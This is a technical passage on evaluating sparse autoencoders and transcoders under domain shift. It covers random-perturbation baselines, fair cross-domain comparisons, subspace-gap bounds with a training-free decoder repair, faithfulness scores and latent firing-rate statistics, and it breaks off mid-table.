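Checking reconstruction measures only against each other can miss a disagreement with downstream loss. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports only MSE in its main results and checks its SAE rankings against explained variance and cosine similarity. Both also compare the reconstruction with the activation, so they would not reveal an SAE with a low MSE and a high delta loss.

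None of these measures shows whether individual latents correspond to concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse on spliced loss and KL. A version that allowed small adjustments to the random decoder directions matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained ReLU SAEs. A low spliced loss on hospital notes is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has latents for medical concepts.

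### Do reconstruction errors cause unusual damage?

A small MSE would be misleading on every domain if an SAE's errors fell mainly on the directions that matter most to the model. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported evidence that they do. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens of text and replaced each residual-stream activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the activation. Measured by KL divergence, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

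Shrinkage did not explain the difference. Compounding errors across many tokens did not explain it either, since replacing a single token's activation still gave a ratio above 2. Gurnee called the errors pathological and concluded that SAEs make systematic mistakes that a lower reconstruction error might not remove.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced most of the effect to the choice of random points. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random point equally likely to lie in any direction mostly changes the activation in ways that real text rarely does, and these changes affect the model's output less. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already tried random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, but they moved each activation towards the random one, which partly subtracts the original activation,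 and this subtraction has a large effect of its own.

The improved baseline avoids both problems. It changes the activation in the direction of the difference between two random vectors, drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations, and makes the change the same length as the SAE's error. Lee and Heimersheim first reproduced Gurnee's result with the original baseline. With the new one, random changes moved the predictions by about as much as the reconstructions did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, which they don't explain. Using the difference between two real activations gave nearly the same result as using two random vectors.

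So most of the apparent pathology came from an unrealistic comparison, at least in GPT-2 small. A more realistic comparison can also show whether a dictionary's errors on a new domain, such as hospital notes, are unusually harmful. One can compare their effect on loss with that of random changes of the same length, drawn using the covariance of the notes' own activations. If the reconstructions do much more damage, the dictionary is probably missing something that the model relies on. If the damage is similar, the rise in loss is roughly what errors of that size would cause.

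### A fair comparison, step by step

Suppose someone wants to know how well a dictionary trained on web text covers hospital notes. The gap between its published FVU and its FVU on the notes would reflect several differences besides coverage. The following steps remove those other differences.

1. Use the same dictionary size and the same L0. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across sizes is unfair because a larger dictionary can lower the error more easily. In the extreme, an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct anything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, and nobody would learn anything from it. L0 matters for loss as well as for error. Lee and Heimersheim found that, at equal length, the errors of sparser SAEs changed GPT-2's predictions more. With TopK, setting the same $k$ is enough. With JumpReLU or BatchTopK,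 whose L0 can change on the notes, one can train reference dictionaries at several sparsity levels and interpolate to the L0 that the old dictionary has there, as Gao and colleagues did when comparing designs. It is worth repeating the comparison at the old dictionary's source L0, because its L0 on the notes may be low only for lack of suitable latents, as in the toy example.

2. Use the same token positions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the reconstruction error was close to zero on the first few tokens of a sequence and then rose quickly. In the residual stream it went on rising for longer before levelling off. A set of short notes would therefore look easier than a set of long web pages even if the dictionary covered both equally well. The solution is to cut all the text to one length, or to compare errors position by position, and to leave out start, end and padding tokens in both domains.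 Published numbers often differ here. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, while Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on sequences of 1,024.

3. State what the error is relative to. *SynthSAEBench* divides by the total variance around the mean, as in the formula above. The mean should come from the domain under test. Suppose the notes have an MSE of 8 and a variance of 40 around their own mean, but their mean is a squared distance of 10 from the web-text mean. Measuring the spread around the web-text mean gives 50, and the FVU drops from 20% to 16% without any change in the dictionary. Some papers normalise quite differently. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) divides the length of the error by the length of the activation without squaring either, so an error 30% as long as the activation scores 0.30, where the squared ratio would be 0.09. Even standard software has changed its definition: *On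 the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists among SAEBench's outputs an older explained-variance formula marked as incorrect. Reporting the raw error and the variance alongside the ratio avoids most of this confusion.

4. Report the clean loss on both domains. Suppose the clean loss is 1.0 on web text and 3.0 on the notes, and the dictionary adds 0.4 to both. The measure in *Tokenized SAEs*, which divides the added loss by the clean loss, gives 40% on the web text and 13% on the notes, although the damage is the same. A high clean loss is also a warning that the model itself may understand the notes poorly. Giving the clean, spliced and ablated losses separately lets readers compute whichever ratio they prefer. Adding the KL shows whether the predictions changed in ways that the loss does not reflect.

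5. Compare with a reference dictionary trained or fine-tuned on notes, and test both dictionaries on notes that the reference has not trained on. Suppose the old dictionary has an FVU of 20% on web text and 30% on the notes, and the reference has 26% on the notes. Of the 10-point rise, 4 points are the coverage gap. The other 6 arise because the notes are harder to reconstruct, even for a dictionary that has learned from them.

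The last step takes the most resources, and people are most likely to skip it. Without it, the 10-point rise looks like a 10-point coverage gap.

Measuring delta loss reliably takes more text than measuring FVU. When Lieberum and colleagues broke their results down by position, delta loss was too noisy for them to reliably measure the effect of position. Their averages used 2,048 sequences, or about 2 million tokens. Running the old dictionary and the reference on the same tokens makes the comparison less noisy, because some tokens are hard for both.

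### A stale dictionary or a changed representation?

Gupte and colleagues used a reference of this kind in their study of models trained on their own output. Their use of control copies trained on the same amount of real text is worth borrowing elsewhere. They scored every dictionary on ordinary web text, so the model changed while the text stayed the same. After each round of training, on about 5 million tokens, they tested the original SAE unchanged, and then a version fine-tuned on the new model's activations.

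The control matters because any further training moves a model's activations away from those the SAE learned from. Let $E_{\mathrm{frozen}}$ be the error of the original SAE on a given model and $E_{\mathrm{tuned}}$ the error of the fine-tuned one. The difference between them is the staleness penalty for that model. The effect of training on synthetic text, over and above training in general, then splits as follows:

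$$\underbrace{E_{\mathrm{frozen}}^{\mathrm{syn}} - E_{\mathrm{frozen}}^{\mathrm{real}}}_{\text{difference with the old SAE}} = \underbrace{\big(E_{\mathrm{frozen}}^{\mathrm{syn}} - E_{\mathrm{tuned}}^{\mathrm{syn}}\big) - \big(E_{\mathrm{frozen}}^{\mathrm{real}} - E_{\mathrm{tuned}}^{\mathrm{real}}\big)}_{\text{difference in staleness}} + \underbrace{E_{\mathrm{tuned}}^{\mathrm{syn}} - E_{\mathrm{tuned}}^{\mathrm{real}}}_{\text{difference after fine-tuning}}$$

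For example, suppose the old SAE has an FVU of 30% on the self-trained model and 22% on the control, and fine-tuning it on each model lowers these to 20% and 19%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 1, so 7 points were due to the old SAE being stale. If most of the gap had remained, that would suggest that the self-trained model's activations had become harder to describe with any dictionary of that kind.

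After five rounds of self-training, the models' loss on held-out real text was 0.75 above the control's for Pythia-160M and 0.38 above it for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia, the original SAEs' error grew with all three dictionary sizes and all three architectures tested, and the largest dictionary was affected most. On Gemma, the increase in error was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of the difference in error, and nearly all of it at every Gemma layer tested, so the main problem was that the original dictionaries were out of date.

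This result has two limitations. A small difference in L0 remained at layer 19 after fine-tuning, so that comparison was not at exactly equal sparsity. Fine-tuning also starts from the old directions, so if it had failed to close the gap, the researchers could not have known whether the activations were harder to describe or the SAE was stuck near its starting point. A dictionary trained from scratch would separate these possibilities.

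The same comparison works for image models. People often adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a particular kind of image with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* examines whether an SAE trained once on the original CLIP remains reliable after this adaptation. It compares three setups: the original CLIP with a generic SAE, the adapted CLIP with the same SAE, and the adapted CLIP with an SAE trained for the new domain.

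As the images moved further from ImageNet, the generic SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity got worse, and so did the model's accuracy when it worked from the reconstructions. The SAE also used its latents differently, and they distinguished less well between image classes. Retraining the SAE on the adapted model's activations recovered much of the lost quality, which suggests a coverage gap. But the three setups can't show how much of that gap came from the new images rather than the adapted weights. Testing the original CLIP with an SAE trained on the new images would have separated the two.

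An earlier study was more optimistic. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) took an SAE trained on CLIP and tested it on CLIP adapted with MaPLe, a method based on learned prompts. The test kept or removed the most active latents for each class and measured how classification changed on 11 datasets. The results did not differ significantly between SAE inputs from the original model and from the adapted one. The contrast may be due to the type of adaptation, but it may also be due to the measure, because classification can survive the loss of much of what an activation contains if the latents that separate the classes still work.

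### Published results by domain

Few published dictionaries come with a breakdown of their quality by domain. The Gemma Scope paper has one for parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources that the SAEs were not trained on. It covers SAEs with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. Delta loss was lowest on DeepMind's mathematics dataset, possibly because its text is formulaic. It was highest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

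That would be a coverage gap of the kind the frequency argument predicts. But the breakdown gives only delta loss and has no reference dictionary for any subset. An SAE of the same size trained on European languages might also have had a high delta loss on Europarl, for instance because the text mixes many languages and so contains more concepts. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) provides more direct evidence from tests of dictionaries on Russian text, chemistry and United Nations debates.

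Gemma Scope compares its base SAEs with an imperfect reference, a set of SAEs trained on the chat model's activations. Lieberum and colleagues collected those activations on the same web-style documents they used for the base SAEs, wrapped in the chat format's markers, and then tested both sets of SAEs on real responses. A reference trained on real conversations might have shown a larger gap.

The successor collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), provides dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It reports FVU and delta loss on text from the same distribution as the training data, without a breakdown by domain. But every dictionary also has a version for the chat model, fine-tuned from the original on real user prompts and the model's responses. Anyone with chat logs can run both versions on the chat model's activations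 and measure the gap without training anything. The result is less informative for logs unlike ordinary chat, such as those of a coding agent, because equal performance may only mean that neither version has learned from that kind of text.

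## Shift of the subspace the model uses

Training a reference dictionary can take hours of compute and a lot of target text. Lim and colleagues propose a measure that needs only a few thousand target activations. It calculates the distance between the main directions of those activations and those of the dictionary. They prove a link between this distance and the error that adapting the dictionary could remove, and they also built a repair that closes the distance in seconds. But measurements on real dictionaries fit the proofs less well.

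### The distance between two subspaces

The measure starts from the second-moment matrix of the activations:

$$M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top M u$ is the average squared length of the activations along $u$. The eigenvectors of $M$ are perpendicular directions ranked by this quantity, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$ are its values along them. Lim and colleagues call the span of the first $r$ eigenvectors on the target text the active subspace. If these eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix $U_T$, then $\Pi_T = U_T U_T^\top$ projects onto that subspace.

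For the dictionary, they put the decoder directions $d_i$ into the columns of a matrix $W$ and take its first $r$ left singular vectors. These are the top eigenvectors of $WW^\top = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$, and $\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ projects onto the space they span. The distance is

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_T - \Pi_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_F = \sqrt{2 \textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{r} \sin^2 \theta_j}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the angles between the two subspaces. Lim and colleagues call $\Delta$ the faithfulness gap. "Subspace gap" is a safer name here, because it is not the coverage gap. It is zero when the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ when they are perpendicular, which is 11.31 for $r = 64$.

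Because $M$ is not centred on the mean, a change in the average activation also counts as a shift. Gupte and colleagues use the centred covariance in their version of the analysis. The centred covariance is arguably closer to what latents have to cover, since an SAE's constant vector can account for a change in the mean.

### Two bounds

The first bound limits how far the active subspace can move. Let $\Pi_S$ and $M_S$ be the projector and second-moment matrix for the source, and let $\gamma_S = \lambda_r(M_S) - \lambda_{r+1}(M_S)$ be the eigengap, the drop in eigenvalue just after the last direction included. Then

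$$\lVert \Pi_T - \Pi_S \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_S}\, \lVert M_T - M_S \rVert_F$$

If the eigengap is large, a small change in second moments moves the subspace only a little. The bound is a variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how far eigenvectors move when a matrix changes. The original theorem requires a gap between eigenvalues of the old matrix and those of the new one. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) proves a version that needs a gap only within one matrix, as the bound here does.

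The main text of Lim and colleagues' paper has $\sqrt{2}$ in place of 2, but their proof gives 2, and a simple example shows that $\sqrt{2}$ is wrong. Suppose the source has second moments of 1 and 0 along two directions, and the target has 0.5 and just over 0.5. With $r = 1$, the main direction turns by 90 degrees, which is a distance of 1.41. The change in $M$ is 0.71 and the eigengap is 1, so a constant of $\sqrt{2}$ would limit the distance to 1.

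The second bound relates the subspace gap to error. Let $L(\Pi)$ be the average squared error when a projection $\Pi$ replaces the dictionary on target activations. The best possible projection of rank $r$ is $\Pi_T$, and the excess error of any other one satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma_T}{2}\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}}) - L(\Pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_D}{2}\Delta^2$$

where all the eigenvalues are the target's. To see why, let $p_i$ be the share of the $i$-th target eigenvector that the dictionary's subspace captures. The excess error is what the dictionary loses on the first $r$ directions minus what it gains on the others:

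$$\sum_{i \le r} \lambda_i (1-p_i) - \sum_{i>r} \lambda_i p_i$$

The weights in each sum add up to $\Delta^2/2$. Replacing every $\lambda_i$ with the largest or smallest value it can take in its sum gives the two bounds.

A rotation in two dimensions illustrates both bounds. Suppose source activations have an average squared length of 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction, and a rank-1 dictionary has learned the first. Target activations have the same pattern, rotated by an angle $\theta$. The dictionary's error on the target is $1 + 8\sin^2\theta$, while the best direction has an error of 1. The excess error is 0.24 at 10 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees, and 8 at 90 degrees. At 30 degrees, the distance $\Delta$ is 0.71 and both sides of the second bound equal 2. The first bound allows a distance of up to 1.41, twice the true value.

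In more dimensions, the two sides of the second bound can be far apart. Suppose the target's eigenvalues are 100, 10, 9 and 1, and $r = 2$. A dictionary that spans the first and third directions has an excess error of 1, and one that spans the second and fourth has an excess error of 99, but the subspace gap is the same for both. The excess error is zero exactly when the gap is zero. Lim and colleagues describe controlling the gap as equivalent to controlling the excess error, which is true only in this sense.

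A sparse dictionary's reconstruction can also be far from the projection, even when the subspaces match, because its encoder picks only a few latents per token. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where their bound on the change in next-token loss has a second term for the difference between the projection and the reconstruction.

### What the gap looks like in real models

Lim and colleagues trained transcoders and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, with 32 latents per activation dimension. They then used target text with what they call a temporal shift (FineWeb web text from after each model's training cutoff), a domain shift (EDGAR financial filings) and an adversarial shift (HaluEval prompts designed to induce hallucinations).

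The table shows the subspace gaps measured in the paper at $r = 64$. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the typical distance between two random 64-dimensional subspaces, $\sqrt{2r(1 - r/D)}$.

| Dictionary | Source text | FineWeb | EDGAR | HaluEval | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 | 10.83 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 | 11.14 |
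| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 | 10.83 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 | 11.14 |

The measure works roughly as intended for transcoders, whose gap rises slightly on newer web text and a lot on filings and adversarial prompts. The SAEs, however, already have a gap of almost 10 out of a possible 11.31 on the text they were trained on, which corresponds to an overlap of about a quarter with the active subspace. On filings and adversarial prompts, they are about as far from the active subspace as a random subspace would be, so the measure could barely register a larger shift.

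Lim and colleagues calculate the share of the projection error that comes from the dictionary's choice of subspace and could therefore be repaired. This measure has the same problem, since for the Pythia SAE it is about 99% on source text, where there is no shift.

The likely reason is that $WW^\top$ counts every latent equally, however rarely or weakly it fires. Suppose the activations have an average squared length of 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and a dictionary has one latent for the first direction and four nearly parallel latents for the second. The dictionary can reconstruct every activation well, but its main direction is the second one, so the gap is at its maximum at $r = 1$ and zero at $r = 2$. Similarly, the 24,576 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, so the gap at $r = 768$ would be zero for any target. A single value of $\Delta$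 therefore means little unless it is compared with values at other ranks, the gap on source text, and the random value.

### A repair without training

Lim and colleagues' repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes the decoder and leaves the encoder alone. It has two steps.

1. Estimate $M_T$ from about 2,000 unlabelled target prompts and find its top $r$ eigenvectors. Then replace the decoder with $\widetilde{W} = U_T\, Q\, U_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top W$, where $U_{\mathrm{dec}}$ holds the decoder's main directions and $Q$ is a rotation. Among all rotations, GAE picks the one that keeps $\widetilde{W}$ closest to $W$, which has an exact solution. The gap is now zero by construction, but everything in the decoder outside its first $r$ directions is lost.

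2. Run the unchanged encoder on 2,048 target activations $x_n$ to get their latent activations $f_n$. Then choose the decoder and constant vector that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x_n - Wf_n - b\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{geom}}\lVert (I-\Pi_T)W\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{pres}}\lVert W - \widetilde{W}\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is reconstruction error, the second penalises directions that leave the active subspace, and the third keeps the decoder near the result of step 1. With the encoder fixed, this is a regression with an exact solution. A run takes 0.5 seconds on GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds on Pythia, not counting the search for good settings.

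### Scoring faithfulness

Lim and colleagues wanted to know whether the latents that look important drive the model's output. Their main score is adapted from comprehensiveness, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the drop in predicted probability after removing the words that an explanation marks as important.

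Lim and colleagues remove latents instead of words. Let $\ell_0$ be the logit (the model's raw score) of the target token when the full reconstruction replaces the activation, $\ell_{\setminus m}$ the logit after removing the top $m$ latents, and $\ell_\varnothing$ the logit after removing all of them. Normalised comprehensiveness is

$$\mathrm{nComp} = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\setminus 32}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_\varnothing|}$$

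The normalised area over the perturbation curve (nAOPC) is the average of the same ratio over $m = 1, 2, 4, \dots, 128$. Higher is meant to be better for both metrics. If the full reconstruction gives a logit of 10, the empty reconstruction gives 6, and removing the top 32 latents gives 4, then nComp is 1.5. A score above 1 means that the remaining latents together lower the token's logit below its value under the empty reconstruction.

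Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) introduced the name nAOPC in *Normalized AOPC*, but their version is different. For each input, it finds the highest and lowest scores any ordering of the features could reach and rescales the raw score between them, so the result stays between 0 and 1. They introduced it because raw scores depend on how many features a model relies on. In their example, perfectly correct explanations of two linear models score 0.75 and 0.90, only because the second model depends mostly on one input. The same probably applies to dictionaries, so one that concentrates its effect in a few latents would score higher.

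Comprehensiveness can also rise without better understanding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an algorithm that raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of clinical trial reports, while the accuracy measure stayed at 58.2. Lim and colleagues compute every logit in their version from the dictionary's reconstructions, so nComp does not compare them with the unmodified model. Only their third score, the size of the delta loss, makes that comparison.

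### Results against other methods

The comparison covers six alternatives. One leaves the dictionary unchanged, and one trains it on source text with extra weight on badly reconstructed inputs (tilted training). The others fine-tune it on the target, retrain it from scratch on the target, add a second dictionary trained on the first one's errors (SAEBoost), or retrain it on text the model generated (FaithfulSAE). The first table gives nComp.

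| Setting | Unchanged | Tilted | Fine-tuned | Retrained | Second dictionary | Own text | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder, FineWeb | 1.017 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 1.118 | 1.476 | 1.186 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 transcoder, EDGAR | 1.025 | 0.999 | 1.117 | 1.034 | 1.542 | 1.134 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 transcoder, HaluEval | 0.737 | 0.732 | 0.579 | 0.528 | 0.921 | 0.740 | 0.963 |
| Pythia transcoder, FineWeb | 1.091 | 1.043 | 1.249 | 1.315 | 1.296 | 1.056 | 1.354 |
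| Pythia transcoder, EDGAR | 0.828 | 0.981 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 1.297 | 0.822 | 1.652 |
| Pythia transcoder, HaluEval | 1.021 | 1.104 | 1.502 | 1.393 | 1.530 | 1.171 | 1.693 |
| GPT-2 SAE, FineWeb | 0.796 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.856 | 0.786 | 0.760 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2 SAE, EDGAR | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.687 | 0.797 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2 SAE, HaluEval | 1.134 | 0.987 | 1.155 | 1.276 | 1.243 | 1.082 | 1.303 |
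| Pythia SAE, FineWeb | 1.536 | 1.486 | 1.618 | 1.681 | 1.451 | 1.642 | 1.677 |
| Pythia SAE, EDGAR | 1.690 | 1.787 | 1.832 | 1.848 | 1.598 | 1.769 | 1.946 |
| Pythia SAE, HaluEval | 1.425 | 1.762 | 1.880 | 1.855 | 1.830 | 1.678 | 1.885 |

The second gives the size of the delta loss in thousandths, where lower is better.

| Setting | Unchanged | Tilted | Fine-tuned | Retrained | Second dictionary | Own text | GAE |
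|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder, FineWeb | 28.1 | 28.3 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 transcoder, EDGAR | 20.1 | 19.8 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-2 transcoder, HaluEval | 47.3 | 52.3 | 10.5 | 276.3 | 21.2 | 58.6 | 1.4 |
| Pythia transcoder, FineWeb | 27.8 | 27.1 | 26.4 | 40.5 | 28.4 | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Pythia transcoder, EDGAR | 30.0 | 29.8 | 28.2 | 32.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 23.0 |
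| Pythia transcoder, HaluEval | 35.4 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 27.6 |
| GPT-2 SAE, FineWeb | 18.5 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 12.0 | 26.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 SAE, EDGAR | 8.9 | 14.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 SAE, HaluEval | 40.6 | 40.1 | 21.8 | 30.0 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 1.7 |
| Pythia SAE, FineWeb | 21.6 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 56.3 | 21.1 | 30.7 | 20.7 |
| Pythia SAE, EDGAR | 17.0 | 16.7 | 13.1 | 26.1 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
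| Pythia SAE, HaluEval | 25.2 | 29.2 | 17.4 | 20.9 | 16.6 | 51.4 | 16.3 |

Counting nAOPC as well, GAE has the best score in 32 of 36 comparisons. It loses three, all on Pythia. Fine-tuning gives the transcoder a slightly lower delta loss on FineWeb, and retraining gives the SAE a slightly higher nComp on FineWeb and a slightly higher nAOPC on EDGAR (0.970 against 0.968). In the remaining comparison, the SAE's nAOPC on HaluEval, GAE ties with three other methods.

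Many of the wins are just as narrow, and the main comparisons have one seed and no error bars. Sampling noise can be larger than the margins. When Lim and colleagues doubled GAE's sample from 2,048 to 4,096 activations for the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, its delta loss rose from 0.0014 to 0.0121, worse than fine-tuning's 0.0105. With 8,192 activations it fell to 0.0018. They also chose GAE's settings separately for each target using nComp and delta loss, though on different prompts from the final test.

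In 6 of the 12 settings, the retrained dictionary had a higher delta loss on the target than the original, even though it had trained on that kind of text. A retrained dictionary that does worse than the original cannot serve as a reference for measuring a coverage gap.

For a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, Lim and colleagues used a public TopK SAE with 131,072 latents and tested only on HaluEval. GAE took about 30 seconds and beat fine-tuning and a second dictionary on all three scores, but it improved only slightly on the unchanged SAE. nComp rose from 0.789 to 0.794, nAOPC rose from 0.572 to 0.597, and delta loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

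### Does closing the gap cause the improvement?

On the GPT-2 transcoder and HaluEval, Lim and colleagues tested each step of the repair separately. Step 1 alone reduced the subspace gap from 7.63 to 0, but nComp fell from 0.74 to 0.44. They attribute this drop to the rotation, which breaks the pairing between encoder and decoder, so a latent still fires for the same concept but its direction no longer points to that concept. Step 2 raised nComp to 0.96, but the gap grew back to 1.59.

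The SAE experiments complicate this account. In four of the six SAE settings, the hyperparameter search selected step 1 without a refit, at rank 512 for GPT-2 and 1,024 for Pythia. The rotation may change the decoder much less at these high ranks, since two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 256 dimensions. The selected ranks ranged from 4 to 1,024 across all twelve settings, so they don't suggest a natural size for the active subspace.

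Fine-tuning can lower the loss without closing the gap between the dictionary's subspace and the active one. On GPT-2 transcoders, it cut the delta loss on HaluEval from 0.0473 to 0.0105 but left angles of 40 to 90 degrees between the two subspaces. Aligning the geometry doesn't guarantee a lower loss either. Lim and colleagues also adapted the Pythia SAE's decoder to FineWeb with two older alignment techniques, subspace alignment and CORAL, and both raised the delta loss from about 0.02 to 0.13 or more.

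GAE raised nComp even on held-out text from the source distribution, from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder and from 0.746 to 0.820 for the Pythia transcoder, with almost no change in delta loss. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between any sample and the full corpus. Refitting the decoder may instead raise nComp for reasons unrelated to shift, in which case part of the gain on the target texts is not recovered coverage.

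The repaired latents seem to keep their meaning. For three groups of words (nationalities, first names and professions), Lim and colleagues used the old dictionary to pick latents and measured how each one pushed the model towards those words on new prompts. After the repair, the direction of the push was the same in 93% to 96% of cases.

Better directions are not enough when a concept is new, because a frozen encoder cannot add a latent for it. This limit may matter less when wrong directions are the main problem, as in the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues on new combinations of concepts. They also found that an SAE's directions gave further dictionary learning a clear head start only for TopK SAEs.

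The earlier toy example shows why. The dictionary has latents for the first, second and fourth concepts, while the target contains the first, second and third. At $r = 3$ the subspace gap is 1.41. Step 1 rotates the fourth latent's direction onto the third concept, which reduces both the subspace gap and the projection error to zero. But the dictionary's actual error falls just from 1.80 to 1.44, because the refit can only adjust the constant vector. The fourth latent still never fires on the target, because its encoder responds only to the fourth concept.

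## Changes in how often latents fire

In the toy example, counting how often each latent fires is enough to find the useless fourth latent, which fires on 5% of source tokens and never on the target. Counting needs only the encoder and some text from each distribution, and unlike an average error, it shows which latents have changed. The counts are harder to interpret, because firing rates can change a lot even when the dictionary covers the target well, and can hardly change when coverage is bad.

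### Latent density

The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Let $p_i$ be the density of latent $i$ on source text and $q_i$ its density on target text. The densities add up to L0, because L0 counts the same firings token by token:

$$L0_S = \sum_i p_i \qquad L0_T = \sum_i q_i$$

A dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 therefore has an average density of about 0.15%. Density varies by many orders of magnitude across latents, so researchers usually plot a histogram of its logarithm. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens and found that log density was roughly normally distributed, without the separate clusters seen in an earlier study. Their training treats a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens and pushes it to fire again, which keeps most densities above about one in ten million. The dictionary wasn't trained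 this way on target text, so a longer left tail there is one of the first things to look for.

The shape of the histogram also depends on the dictionary's design. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares SAEs that all have an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens in SAEs that use the model's gradients, 0.43% in TopK SAEs and 1.10% in SAEs trained end to end. A comparison between source and target text should therefore use the same dictionary on both.

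Dense latents are at the other end of the histogram. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They can dominate L0. Twenty latents that each fire on half of all tokens add 10 to L0, as much as 10,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. A rise in L0 may therefore mean only that a few general-purpose latents are firing more often.

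L0 can also stay almost the same when the coverage gap is large. In the toy example with three latents, it is 1.05 on the source and 1.00 on the target, although the gap is 30 percentage points of FVU. The concept without a latent makes nothing fire, so it adds nothing to the counts. In a TopK dictionary, L0 is fixed, so a higher density for one latent must come with lower densities for others, and comparing latents one by one is still informative.

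### Comparing one latent at a time

The simplest comparison subtracts one density from the other. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this to find out how two collections of text differ, counting the share of documents, not tokens, in which a latent is active. Differences favour common latents, however. A latent that goes from one firing in a million tokens to one in a thousand has a difference of only 0.1 percentage points, although it now fires a thousand times as often. For coverage, the log ratio is usually more useful:

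$$r_i = \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose latent $i$ fires $k_S$ times in the source sample and $k_T$ times in the target sample. If it is rare and its firings are independent, the standard error of the estimated $r_i$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_S} + \frac{1}{k_T}}$$

Suppose a latent fires 10 times in a million source tokens and 40 times in a million target tokens. The estimated ratio is 4, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8. If it had fired once and 4 times, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from about 0.4 to 36. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), which looks for latents that respond to slang, requires at least 10 firings before it scores a latent as a classifier, because estimates for rarer latents are unstable.

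Two other problems make the intervals too optimistic. A dictionary has many latents, and testing 65,536 of them at the 5% level would flag about 3,300 even if nothing had changed. Firings also come in bursts, because a hospital note that mentions a drug once will probably mention it again. Ten firings in one note are closer to one observation than to ten, which is a good reason to count documents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) warns more generally that comparisons of latents must separate real differences from sampling variability. A simple check is to split the source documents in half at random and compute the log ratios between the halves. Their spread shows how much variation to expect when the distribution is the same.

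### Silent latents

A latent that never fires in the target sample may still fire occasionally on the target distribution. If its true density is $q$ and its firings are independent, the chance of seeing none in $N$ tokens is $(1-q)^N$, or about $e^{-Nq}$. This chance falls to 5% when $Nq$ is about 3, so if a latent doesn't fire in $N$ tokens, we can say with 95% confidence that its density is below about $3/N$. For one million tokens, that limit is about one firing per 333,000 tokens.

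A latent's silence on the target is more surprising the more often the latent fires on the source. The table gives the chance that a latent stays silent over a million target tokens if its density has not changed.

| Source density | Expected firings | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
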